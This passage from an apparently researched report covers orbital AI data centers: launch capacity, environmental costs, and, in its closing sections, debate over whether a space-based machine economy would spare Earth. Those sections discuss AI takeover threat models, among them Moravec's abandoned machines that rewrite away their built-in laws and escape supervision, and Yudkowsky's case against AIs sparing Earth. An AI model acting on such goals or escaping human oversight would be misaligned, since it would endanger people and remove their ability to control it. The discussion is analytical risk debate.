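SpaceX had meant to catch the booster as well, but a low-fuel alarm cut short the engine burn that should have turned it back toward the tower. The booster headed for the Gulf of Mexico, where its self-destruct system went off. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the company was still looking for the cause of the alarm.

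SpaceX has caught three boosters and flown two of them again. The first reflight was in May 2025, about four months after that booster was caught, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026). The company has not yet flown a Ship twice. In Forethought's table, the cost is $228 per kilogram if a booster flies ten times with a new Ship each time, so the $100 case depends on reusing the Ship as well.

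### Launch licenses and rocket supply

The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, limits how often Starship can fly. Forethought reports that the agency's site approvals allow a total of 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought thinks the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbit to hold a substantial share of the world's computing.

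The FAA's current reviews are for much smaller increases. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reports that the agency is studying a first phase of up to 100 launches a year from SpaceX's Texas site and is taking public comments until 7 December. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, 100 launches would carry less than 0.4 GW. In January the agency finished an environmental study for up to 44 Starship launches a year from a pad in Florida, but as of 1 December it had not published a license for those launches, and neither SpaceX nor the FAA had announced a date for Starship's 16th flight.

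Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nvidia ra mắt siêu máy tính cho trung tâm dữ liệu*. SpaceX's record for orbital launches in one year is 165, all on Falcon 9.

Other rockets can't make up the shortfall. On 15 November a Vulcan rocket, built by United Launch Alliance, failed and destroyed 40 of Amazon's communications satellites, and Saxena reports that Vulcan could stay grounded for months. On 20 October SpaceX had also stopped Falcon 9 launches from Florida for at least six weeks to make room for Starship. Tom Stroup, president of the Satellite Industry Association, warned that orbital computing could easily take up all available launch capacity. SpaceX decides whether to sell space on its rockets or fill them with its own satellites, so a shortage would hurt its competitors first.

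### A slow and a fast build-out

Forethought describes two ways the next few years could go, and says it is especially uncertain about both.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reuse begins | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between a Starship's flights | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches in a year | 1,095 in 2031 | More than 10,000 |
| Computing in orbit | About 4 GW in 2031 | Up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |

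In Forethought's slow scenario, orbital computing is negligible compared with the roughly 100 GW that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by 2030. It could easily grow even more slowly, because the scenario assumes that each of the 18 Starships would fly about 61 times in a year, nearly twice as many flights as any Falcon booster has made in total. That leaves six days between flights, while SpaceX's record, set with Falcon, is nine. If each Starship lasted only 25 flights, SpaceX would need 44 of them.

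The fast scenario requires several unlikely things to happen at once. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, 100 GW would take about 27,000 launches, and the chips would cost $2.6 trillion. Forethought expects chip production to limit growth before rockets do. It concludes that orbital data centers probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though they could account for much or even most of the new construction during the 2030s.

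Starship met one early condition of the fast scenario when it began putting working Starlink satellites into orbit in 2026. The next condition is rapid reuse in 2027. SpaceX would have to fly a caught Ship again within days, catch both stages on the same mission, and repeat this until some vehicles had made about ten flights. It would also need two more Starship factories by the end of that year. If a Ship still takes months to prepare for its second flight at the end of 2027, the fast scenario will no longer be possible, though the slow one could remain possible until about 2030.

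The FAA's decision on the Texas site will matter less than what the agency does next, because even 100 launches a year is less than a tenth of what the slow scenario needs. SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellites from 2027, and it could resolve the disagreement about mass by publishing their weight and the power their chips draw. The same 1,095 launches would carry about 8 GW instead of 4 if the satellites weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and 16 GW if they meet Musk's figure of 10.

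## What Earth gains and loses when computing moves to orbit

Suppose launches become cheap enough for companies to put 100 GW of computing into orbit, and every gigawatt there replaces one on the ground. This scenario shows the most that Earth could gain, because companies might instead build in both places.

### Electricity, land and water

The largest and least disputed gain from moving computing to orbit is the electricity it frees on Earth. Running 100 GW of computing for a year takes 876 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity. Other customers could use that power, or utilities could build fewer plants.

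How much land orbital computing saves depends on how data centers on Earth would have been powered. Forethought estimates that 100 GW of solar-powered data centers would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, mostly with panels. The upper figure is about the size of Lebanon. Gas-powered data centers need much less land. Land used for solar is not always lost to nature, either. Shade from panels can help plants grow in a desert, and Forethought thinks some solar farms could be good for the land.

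People disagree most about water. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (Pultarova, 2026), a report for Space.com, says data centers take huge amounts from already strained reservoirs. Forethought considers such claims somewhat overblown, since even a hundred times today's US data center capacity would probably use a fairly small share of the country's water.

Both can be right, because one is about particular places and the other about national totals. Evaporative cooling uses about 1.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Cooling 100 GW entirely this way would use about 1.25 cubic kilometers a year, or 0.03% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide. But a single one-gigawatt site would evaporate about 9 million gallons a day, 18 times the amount that now triggers a public vote in Grove City, Ohio. Operators can avoid most of this water use with dry coolers, which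 use more electricity. Moving computing to orbit could therefore save a dry town a lot of water, even though it would save little of the world's supply.

### Carbon

The carbon comparison also depends on what the satellites replace. Gas-fired power emits roughly half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the figure Bargatin and colleagues use. At that rate, powering 100 GW of computing on the ground with gas would emit about 438 million tons a year, more than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

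*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the climate impact of launching a kilogram of hardware and letting it burn up later. The result is in carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. For a Starship that flies 20 times, the estimate is 34.4 kilograms per kilogram of payload. Fuel and rocket manufacturing contribute 21.2 kilograms, and nitrogen oxides from re-entry contribute the rest. The table applies these figures to 100 GW, with satellites that last five years.

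| Where the 100 GW runs | Million tons of CO₂ equivalent a year |
|---|---|
| Ground, gas | 438 |
| Ground, solar and batteries | 30 |
| Orbit, 10 kg per kilowatt (launch and re-entry only) | 7 |
| Orbit, 41 kg per kilowatt (launch and re-entry only) | 28 |

Computing in orbit clearly emits less than computing on the ground with gas power, but not necessarily less than computing on the ground with solar power. The solar figure includes making the panels and batteries, while the orbital figures leave out making the satellites. Forethought similarly estimates that an orbital fleet would emit 20 to 45 times less than sites on a gas-powered grid, and 2 to 5 times less than off-grid sites with solar panels and some gas. It expects a fully renewable site on the ground to emit less than an orbital one.

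Ohs and colleagues also compared the same small solar-powered computer on the ground and in orbit over five years. At full load, its processor caused twice the emissions in orbit as on the ground if launched on a Falcon 9, and 1.6 times if launched on a Starship. These ratios are much lower than the tenfold difference Scientific American reported from the same research.

Even the lower ratios depend heavily on the battery. The solar panels alone produce cleaner power in orbit, at 6.3 to 7.5 grams per kilowatt-hour compared with 14.0 on the ground. Ground power is cleaner only when a battery must also be launched, and a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit could carry a much smaller one. However, the model counts only five years of use from the ground system's panels, which could last 25.

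A much higher estimate of launch emissions could erase most of orbit's advantage over gas. Andrew Wilson, who studies the sustainability of spaceflight at Glasgow Caledonian University, told Pultarova that each Starship launch produces about 76,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 27 times the carbon dioxide from burning the fuel. Pultarova gives no breakdown, though soot and water vapor at high altitude could account for part of the difference. Keeping 100 GW in orbit would take between 1,300 and 5,500 launches a year, depending on the weight of the fleet. At Wilson's figure, those launches would produce between about 100 million and 415 million tons a year, and the higher total is nearly as much as gas.

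### What stays on Earth

Chip factories would stay on Earth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, used roughly 25 TWh of electricity and 100 million tons of water in 2023 to make chips of every kind. That electricity is about 5% of what data centers use, so moving the finished chips to orbit would still relieve most of the demand for power. The carbon from making memory is harder to avoid. In Ohs and colleagues' model of a solar-powered computer on the ground, manufacturing causes more than 90% of the working memory's emissions.

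Mines and satellite factories would have to produce more, because operators would replace whole satellites about every five years. To maintain 100 GW in orbit, factories would have to build 200,000 tons of satellites a year if the satellites weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or 820,000 tons if they weigh 41.

Rockets also need fuel from Earth. A Starship burns 1,030 tons of methane per flight, and the methane for 1,300 to 5,500 flights contains 19 to 79 TWh of energy. That is 2% to 9% of the electricity the satellite fleet would supply to its chips in a year. The plants that chill the methane and oxygen use additional power. Launch sites and ground stations still need land and the acceptance of people who live nearby.

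### The traffic a permanent fleet needs

SpaceX's million satellites would draw an average of 175 GW. If each lasts five years, 200,000 must come down every year, and rockets must launch 200,000 replacements to keep the fleet the same size. The figures in the table are based on 150 tons per Starship.

| | 10 kg per kilowatt | 41 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the fleet | 1.75 million tons | 7.2 million tons |
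| Launches a year | 2,300 | 9,600 |
| Launches a day | 6 | 26 |
| Mass that re-enters each year | 350,000 tons | 1.4 million tons |

There were 324 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. The heavier case is probably closer to SpaceX's design, since Pultarova cites estimates of up to 7.5 tons per satellite, or 43 kilograms per kilowatt. She also cites a higher launch count, about 15,300 a year, which corresponds to roughly 100 tons per flight.

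About 500 objects a year were re-entering the atmosphere at the time of the Science News article *Satellite space junk might wreak havoc on the stratosphere*. A million satellites with five-year lives would add 200,000 re-entries a year, or about 550 a day.

### Rocket soot

Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometers up that contains most of Earth's ozone. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for about three years. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more of the Sun's ultraviolet light reach people, crops and wildlife.

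*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) used a climate model to compare two levels of launch traffic in 2030. With 2,040 launches a year, ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.29% in the model. With 884, it fell by 0.17%, though the margin of error for that result includes zero. The ozone layer has been recovering from older pollutants at about 0.3% per decade, so the larger loss would cancel roughly ten years of recovery.

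These results don't apply directly to Starship. Much of the loss came from chlorine in the exhaust of solid-fuel boosters, which Starship doesn't use. Starship also burns methane, which burns more cleanly than the kerosene in Falcon 9. Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, told Pultarova that Starship burns so much more fuel that each launch could still produce about as much soot as a Falcon launch. Even then, Starship would produce far less soot per ton of satellite, because it would carry more than eight times the payload.

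The number of launches could outweigh that improvement. The rockets in Revell and colleagues' larger scenario release about two tons of soot each on average. If Starship released as much, SpaceX's full fleet would put 4,900 to 20,000 tons a year into the stratosphere. Revell and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which 10,000 tons a year thinned the ozone layer in the Northern Hemisphere by up to 16 Dobson units, around 5% of its usual thickness.

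### Metal from burned satellites

When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, or alumina, which drift down into the ozone layer. The stratosphere still contains chlorine from banned refrigerants and spray-can gases, mostly in compounds that don't destroy ozone. Those compounds can react on the surface of alumina particles and release chlorine in a form that does. The reaction doesn't use up the particles, so it can continue for years.

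Physics World reports that researchers at the University of Southern California simulated a burning satellite atom by atom and found that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide, or 12% of its mass. The particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. The team expected the constellations planned in 2024 to produce about 360 tons a year, an increase of 646% over natural levels, according to *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*, a press release from the American Geophysical Union. If data center satellites leave the same share of their mass as oxide, SpaceX's fleet would produce between 42,000 and 172,000 tons a year.

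No published simulation in this group tests exactly that range, but several come close enough to suggest what might happen.

| Alumina per year | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tons | Temperatures change by up to 1.5°C high over the poles, and winds around the South Pole weaken by 10% |
| 18,000 tons | Little effect on ozone |
| 5 million tons | Ozone layer thins by 10% |

The first result comes from NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025). Lead researcher Chris Maloney and his colleagues think the weaker winds would shrink the ozone hole over Antarctica, but they want to repeat the work with a model that includes the chemistry. The other two results come from Revell and colleagues, who ran the 18,000-ton case themselves and cite the 5-million-ton case from research on cooling the planet with alumina. If ozone loss rose in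 proportion to alumina, SpaceX's fleet would thin the layer by 0.1% to 0.3%. The proportional relationship is only a guess, because the effect also depends on particle size and where the particles collect.

Re-entry heats the air enough to form nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Ohs and colleagues assume that each kilogram of re-entering satellite produces 0.4 kilograms of them. For SpaceX's fleet, that comes to 140,000 to 570,000 tons a year. Revell and colleagues left out re-entry and included only 3,400 tons from launches. The true total could be higher than Ohs and colleagues estimate, because they count only the satellites, and a returning Starship also heats the air even though it doesn't burn up.

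About 10% of the particles in the stratosphere already contain metals from satellites and rockets, according to *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* (Barker, Marais and McDowell, 2024). Engineers usually design satellites to burn up completely so that no pieces hit anyone, but the review *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that these designs may leave more material in the air.

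SpaceX has proposed disposal orbits for its higher satellites, which would keep their metal out of the atmosphere. Forethought thinks such orbits may become necessary if the pollution proves dangerous. But the satellites would need extra fuel, and disposing of SpaceX's whole fleet this way would leave between 3.5 and 14 million tons of hardware in these orbits per decade. The dead satellites would be unable to steer away from a collision.

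### Collisions and debris

Two satellites that collide in low orbit can break into thousands of fragments, which may hit other satellites and create more. This chain reaction is called Kessler syndrome when fragments form faster than air resistance can remove them. Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina, called a million satellites "completely unsafe for collisions" in Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026).

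SpaceX's best answer is its record, in which Forethought finds no confirmed case of debris disabling a Starlink satellite in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation. The satellites automatically make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, or 35 to 40 each. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one every second. The rate per satellite could also rise as orbits fill up, unless operators keep their satellites in well-separated lanes.

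A failed satellite can't steer. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) reports that about 1% of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit. The same rate would leave 10,000 of a million satellites drifting. Below 600 km, air resistance usually pulls them down within years, but at 1,000 km it can take centuries.

*Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) calculates how many satellites a constellation can hold before fragments begin to multiply. Below that limit, satellites may still break up, but the number of fragments doesn't tend to grow. For SpaceX's data centers, the calculation uses the mass and area of an existing Starlink satellite, 575 kilograms and 37 square meters. SpaceX has since told the FCC to expect about 800 square meters per satellite. A satellite with more than 20 times the area is much more likely to be hit, so the limit is probably lower than calculated.

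These problems are hard to solve together because raising a satellite's orbit eases some and worsens others. Forethought suggests using higher orbits to ease crowding, and Boley and colleagues calculate that a dawn-dusk orbit needs to be about 1,400 km up to avoid Earth's shadow all year. But at higher altitudes debris lasts longer, radiation is stronger, and satellites stay sunlit later into the night. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends staying below 600 km.

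### The night sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers mean brighter objects, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. In a very dark place, people can see stars down to about magnitude 6. The IAU asks operators to keep satellites orbiting at 550 km fainter than magnitude 7, but most satellites are still brighter than that.

Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, considers the largest designs, which put 5 GW of solar panels on one structure. With cells that turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, the panels would cover 15 square kilometers, or a square almost 4 km on each side. This is 140,000 times the panel area of a current Starlink satellite, which appears at about magnitude 6 to 7.5. If brightness rises in proportion to panel area, as Marcy assumes, the structure would be about 13 magnitudes brighter,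 at about −7 to −5.5, which is brighter than Venus. It would look nearly as wide as the Moon and be visible for 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise, even against a blue sky.

Twenty such structures would supply 100 GW. The brightness estimate is rough, because a flat array facing the Sun might not reflect light the way a much smaller satellite does. Marcy also says a structure would hide a star for several seconds (minutes in the paper's abstract), but an object 4 km wide moving at 7.6 km per second would cover it for about half a second. The structures may never fly, since even Starcloud has applied to launch separate satellites instead.

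Boley and colleagues modeled each of SpaceX's smaller satellites as a dull sphere with a cross-section of 800 square meters. They placed the roughly 1.2 million satellites listed in a SpaceX filing in their orbits and counted how many a person could see at 6 p.m. in winter, 30 degrees from the equator. About 98,000 would be brighter than magnitude 5, compared with about 500 stars. Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites would add about 7,100. A 100 GW fleet of SpaceX's satellites would be about half the size of the one they modeled, but bright satellites would still greatly outnumber stars.

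The count depends on how well the builders can dim their satellites. Boley and colleagues' formula gives a satellite overhead at 550 km a magnitude of about −0.5 at sunset, 1,000 times brighter than the IAU's limit. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) models the panels, radiators and body separately and finds a typical brightness of about magnitude 6, with flashes of magnitude 2 to 4 when sunlight glints off the panels. At that typical brightness, most satellites would be barely visible to the naked eye.

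The satellites would still interfere with telescopes. The Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs wide areas of sky to find things that move or change. Jangid and colleagues simulated 998,240 satellites over a year of its planned exposures. On the worst nights, 80% of the telescope's pointings contained at least one sunlit satellite, and the average over the year was about 20%. Even with several countermeasures, exposures near twilight would typically lose 5% to 10% of their pixels. Lawler told Scientific American that some astronomers use twilight to search for asteroids that could hit Earth, so the losses would affect more than basic research.

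Jangid and colleagues may overstate the effect of SpaceX's first satellites. They assumed 400 kilowatts per satellite instead of an average of 175, and orbits above 686 km, where SpaceX can't yet deploy. But they found streaks throughout the year even with a tenth of the fleet. Paint that dims the satellites wouldn't help infrared telescopes much, since van Berkel points out that each satellite would radiate about 100 kilowatts of heat. Infrared and radio astronomers also can't avoid interference by observing when the satellites are in Earth's shadow, because the satellites still emit heat and radio waves there.

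### Who gains and who loses

A town beside a proposed data center would benefit most clearly if the project went to orbit instead. Residents would be spared its noise and its demand for water and power from the start. They would share the downsides of the move with everyone else, but these would be spread so thinly that the town would almost certainly gain more than it lost.

If SpaceX flew its heavier fleet from four sites, each would have six or seven launches a day, and people nearby would also hear sonic booms from Starship's returning stages. Communities in the far north would lose more of the night sky than most, since Boley and colleagues expect part of the satellite ring to stay above the horizon there throughout the winter night. Some alumina may take 30 years to reach the ozone layer, so some of the harm from computing done in the 2030s could fall on people not yet born.

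Whether the biosphere benefits depends mostly on what the satellites replace. If they replace gas turbines, they could prevent hundreds of millions of tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, which might well justify a small loss of ozone. Replacing a solar farm in an empty desert saves little carbon and almost no water, so there is little benefit to offset the damage to the stratosphere.

### What researchers need to measure

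The most urgent thing to measure is how much soot a Starship leaves in the stratosphere. Aircraft or balloons could sample its exhaust trail now, while flights are still rare. At two tons per flight, SpaceX's heavier fleet would emit about 19,000 tons a year, well beyond the amount that caused serious ozone loss in simulations. At 0.2 tons per flight, it would emit about 1,900 tons a year, close to the 1,700 tons in Revell and colleagues' smaller scenario.

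Chemists also need to know what the satellites contain. Universe Monitor's *A new space race could turn our atmosphere into a ‘crematorium’*, an essay by scientists, estimates that a million satellites could leave a million tons of alumina in the upper atmosphere, and notes that builders rarely disclose their materials. With a list of materials, chemists could burn samples in the laboratory, measure the particles and test how quickly they release chlorine. They could then use aircraft to check the results against real re-entries.

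Astronomers could measure the brightness of SpaceX's first Starmind satellites over a full year, including while they climb, descend or tumble out of control. The first few hundred would also begin to show how many fail and how often they must maneuver to avoid other objects. If the satellites lasted ten years instead of five, launches and re-entries would both fall by half.

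## The case that machines would settle in space and leave Earth to people

Companies would own the orbital data centers described so far and run them for paying customers. The claim that machines would settle in space and leave Earth to people concerns a machine economy. In such an economy, AI systems and robots would do most of the production, largely for purposes other than human consumption, and would decide for themselves where to build. No such economy exists, so launching a satellite would not test the claim. Its supporters rely on physics, ecology, and guesses about the machines' goals.

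### Schmidhuber and Tipler

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose laboratories developed a type of neural network that Google and Apple later used for speech recognition and translation. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he argues that suitably designed robots would be well suited to space, which is hostile to people. Space also holds nearly all resources, he says, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth's "thin film of biosphere". He expects self-copying robot factories to spread through the asteroid belt and eventually through the galaxy. The same year, he told a conference that AIs would expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

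His view of what goals AIs will have comes from his work since 1990 on programs with what he calls artificial curiosity. Such a program is rewarded for inventing problems it can't yet solve and then solving them, so it doesn't need a person to set its tasks. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AIs with their own goals will go to space because almost all the matter and energy for building more and bigger AIs is there. Today's leading AI systems learn mostly from human text and from tasks that people set, so their successors may not have the same goals as his curious programs.

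His timetable is hard to believe. In 2016 he predicted that the asteroid belt would hold trillions of self-replicating factories in 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. Going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings. If the first began work in 2030, the number would have to double every six months. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

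Schmidhuber also promises people less than his enthusiasm suggests. He thinks some AIs will keep studying living things, but perhaps only until they understand how life works. The others would transform the solar system, and he makes no exception for Earth. He expects many kinds of AIs with partly conflicting goals, so even if most of them left, some might stay and compete with people. He writes in the Scientific American essay that humans won't play a significant role in what follows, and he is content with that.

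In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Frank Tipler (2015), a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, predicts that AIs will leave Earth permanently. He points out that the Sun will one day engulf Earth and that people, unlike AIs, are not adapted to living anywhere else. He expects AIs to colonize the other planets or perhaps take them apart. He sees no reason for AIs and people to fight, because people need only a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe.

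He compares this to early humans' migration out of the East African Rift Valley, now "a terrible desert" that he suggests nobody wants to return to. The comparison weakens his case, because more than 200 million people live in Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania, the countries the rift runs through. In the late nineteenth century, Britain and Germany, whose people descend from those who left Africa, returned and took much of the region by force.

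Tipler also expects AIs to be peaceful. He regards human violence as a remnant of tribal life and thinks AIs will need a non-violent, scientific attitude to adapt to space. But machines could cooperate with one another and still harm people, just as human scientists share their results freely with one another and still experiment on mice.

### The argument from separate habitats

Schmidhuber and Tipler rely on much the same chain of reasoning, which mixes facts with forecasts and assumptions about motive.

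| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Machines need energy and matter, but not air or mild temperatures | Physical fact |
| Space has far more energy and matter than Earth | Physical fact |
| Machines will be able to mine, build and copy themselves in space | Engineering forecast |
| Most of them will prefer to go there | Assumption about motive |
| Species with separate habitats compete little | Ecological fact, if neither can use the other's habitat |
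| Few machines will stay on Earth or come back for it | Assumption about motive |

The physical facts are mostly sound. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 billion billion tons of material, enough for 24 million years at the rate people now extract materials from Earth. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours, whereas a person could throw it off an asteroid a kilometer wide. An economy based in space would therefore have good reason to use asteroids before Earth.

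But the energy and the matter are in different places. Sunlight in the asteroid belt is only about a seventh as strong as near Earth, so factories there would need much larger solar arrays. Earth is also a more valuable source of material than the argument implies, since it makes up about half of all the solid matter between the Sun and the asteroid belt. Chips can run without air or water, but the factories that make them use a lot of water, and nobody has designed a chip factory that could work on an asteroid.

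The ecological step is weaker. *The Limits to AIs* bases it on Gause's law, named after Georgy Gause, a Soviet biologist who grew microbes together in the 1930s. Under this law, two species can't live indefinitely on the same limited resource in the same place, because the better competitor eventually displaces the other. They can coexist if they use the resource in different places. Trees and grasses both need sunlight, but above a certain height on a mountain, the cold stops trees from moving nutrients efficiently, so grasses grow there without competition from trees. The essay raises the possibility of an "AI treeline", beyond which AIs would find it neither interesting nor convenient to expand.

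Grass is safe from trees above the treeline because trees can't grow there. Nothing about Earth keeps machines out in the same way, and they already run here, for now more cheaply than in orbit. People can live only on Earth, while machines could operate both on Earth and in space, so the human habitat lies entirely inside the machines' habitat. In ecology, a species whose habitat lies inside a competitor's survives if it is the stronger competitor there, or if something else keeps the other species away.

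Supporters could answer that machines able to live on Earth might still leave if space suited them better. Earth has night, clouds, strong gravity and eight billion people who might fight back. An AI that cared nothing for people might still choose an unclaimed asteroid over an occupied planet to avoid a war. This version of the argument is stronger than Tipler's because it doesn't require AIs to be kind. It works only while people can make war worth avoiding and unused asteroids remain easy to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that abundant resources elsewhere give an AI no reason to spare Earth.

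### Moravec's wild machines

In *The Age of Robots*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) also expected industry to move into space, but he didn't think distance would make it harmless. He imagined that by about 2050 fully automated companies would do nearly all the world's work and pay taxes that supported everyone in lifelong retirement. High taxes on large, dangerous plants would push these companies off Earth, and so would competition, because they would need to do research on a scale that was cheaper and safer in space. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, let it grow into a laboratory and have it transmit new product designs home.

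At this stage people would still be in charge. Only they could vote, and they would require every company's software to have laws built in. Companies that obeyed these laws would act together against any that did not. A person who wanted to become a powerful robot would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a payment large enough to set up a home in space. In Moravec's account, people keep Earth because they have reserved it by law and can enforce that law, whereas in Tipler's they keep it because AIs lose interest in it.

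When a parent company fails, its research division in space keeps running, but it no longer has an owner, pays taxes or serves customers. Because the division can rewrite itself, its built-in laws gradually stop constraining it. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife," Moravec told the journalist Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview. Elon University preserves the passage in its database of predictions.

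Platt writes that Moravec expected the abandoned machines to compete so hard that they would soon plunder all the asteroids and other material around them in space and turn it into more machines, which would use all the available sunlight. But machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth, Platt continues, and would eventually be tempted to use the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told him, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

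Moravec's own essay is milder. He thought that abandoned companies would probably keep much of the law they started with, and that machines that never died would care enough about their reputations to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger. Still, he wrote that any machine that fell behind its neighbors was likely to be "eaten", and that people who waited too long before upgrading themselves and leaving Earth might routinely be eaten too. A draft chapter, excerpted in Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, goes further and describes an expanding machine civilization that absorbs everything it meets, including whole alien biospheres, and preserves them only as simulations.

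None of this troubled Moravec, because he thought of robots as humanity's children and expected them to re-create people in simulations. He was optimistic about the future of intelligence but not about Earth remaining under human control. He also accepted every physical step of the argument from separate habitats. In his account, the move itself creates the danger because it puts machines where people can no longer supervise them. A radio signal takes about 14 to 31 minutes to reach a typical asteroid in the belt, so nobody on Earth could intervene quickly even if the machines still followed commands.

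### Smith's policy

In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), the economist and blogger Noah Smith writes that people can't really know what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, would want or be able to do. He doesn't predict that AIs will leave Earth. He accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but isn't very afraid that it will, and suggests ways to reduce the risk.

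In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, Smith proposes changing the constraints that AIs face so that AIs and people have less reason to compete over scarce resources. One way he suggests is to develop space faster, because space is far less hostile to robots and computers than to people. He cites Musk's and Bezos's efforts to put data centers in orbit as a sign that this work has begun.

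If Tipler's prediction is right, people could simply wait for the AIs to leave. Under Smith's policy, people would spend money now to make energy and materials cheaper for AIs in space than on Earth. The policy could work even on AIs that would otherwise never have left. It could also fail, even with AIs that prefer space, if the mines and factories they need there aren't ready in time.

In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, Smith also suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a "bliss point", at which it has enough and stops seeking more. Economists usually assume that consumers always want more of something, but Smith notes that people in rich countries already buy more services while their consumption of goods levels off. However, an AI would judge the rewrite by its current goals, so one that wants more energy would have little reason to make itself want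 less.

Developing space would help most with an AI whose demand for resources is large but limited. Suppose a machine economy needed 1,000 terawatts, about 50 times the rate at which people now use energy of all kinds. At Forethought's figure of 50 to 100 square kilometers per gigawatt, generating that much solar power on the ground would cover between a third and two thirds of Earth's land, while generating it in space would cover none. An economy that needed only 100 gigawatts could stay on Earth without much harm, and one with unlimited demand would eventually have a use for both Earth and space.

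The policy may be too slow. Two months after proposing it, Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that AI would overtake human intelligence within the next couple of years, if it hadn't already. In Forethought's slow scenario, companies would have only about 4 GW of computing in orbit by 2031, all of it launched from Earth. A machine economy that got its materials from asteroids would also need mines, refineries and chip factories in space, none of which exist.

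Cheap resources in space wouldn't stop machines from using Earth's as well, so someone would have to enforce the arrangement. Smith doesn't say who in the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes. For now governments could, since they license satellites, control access to the grid and can refuse permission for a mine or a data center. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them, so some government would still be legally responsible for Moravec's abandoned laboratory. Enforcement would work only if machines obeyed their owners or governments were strong enough to stop the ones that didn't.

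Moravec proposed that machines enforce the arrangement. Companies on Earth would already have built-in duties to suppress outlaws, and he suggested extending these duties to defending the planet against threats from space. But he also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", so the defenders would fall further behind the machines they were guarding against. Smith is no more confident about human control. The subtitle of his February 2026 post describes humanity's destiny as "(mostly) out of our hands". If neither people nor their machines can enforce the arrangement, it will last only as long as the AIs find asteroids more worthwhile than Earth.

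## The case that an expanding machine economy would take Earth too

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that space holds far more energy and matter than Earth, but he expects advanced AIs to take Earth as well. He argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded. He first wrote it as a series of Twitter posts, in response to people who want faster AI development and claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

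Yudkowsky's example is an AI that builds a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight the AI would lose through the gap and argues that an AI with no interest in Earth would refuse to give up even that amount.

### Earth's share of sunlight

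The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disk with an area of πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

With a radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

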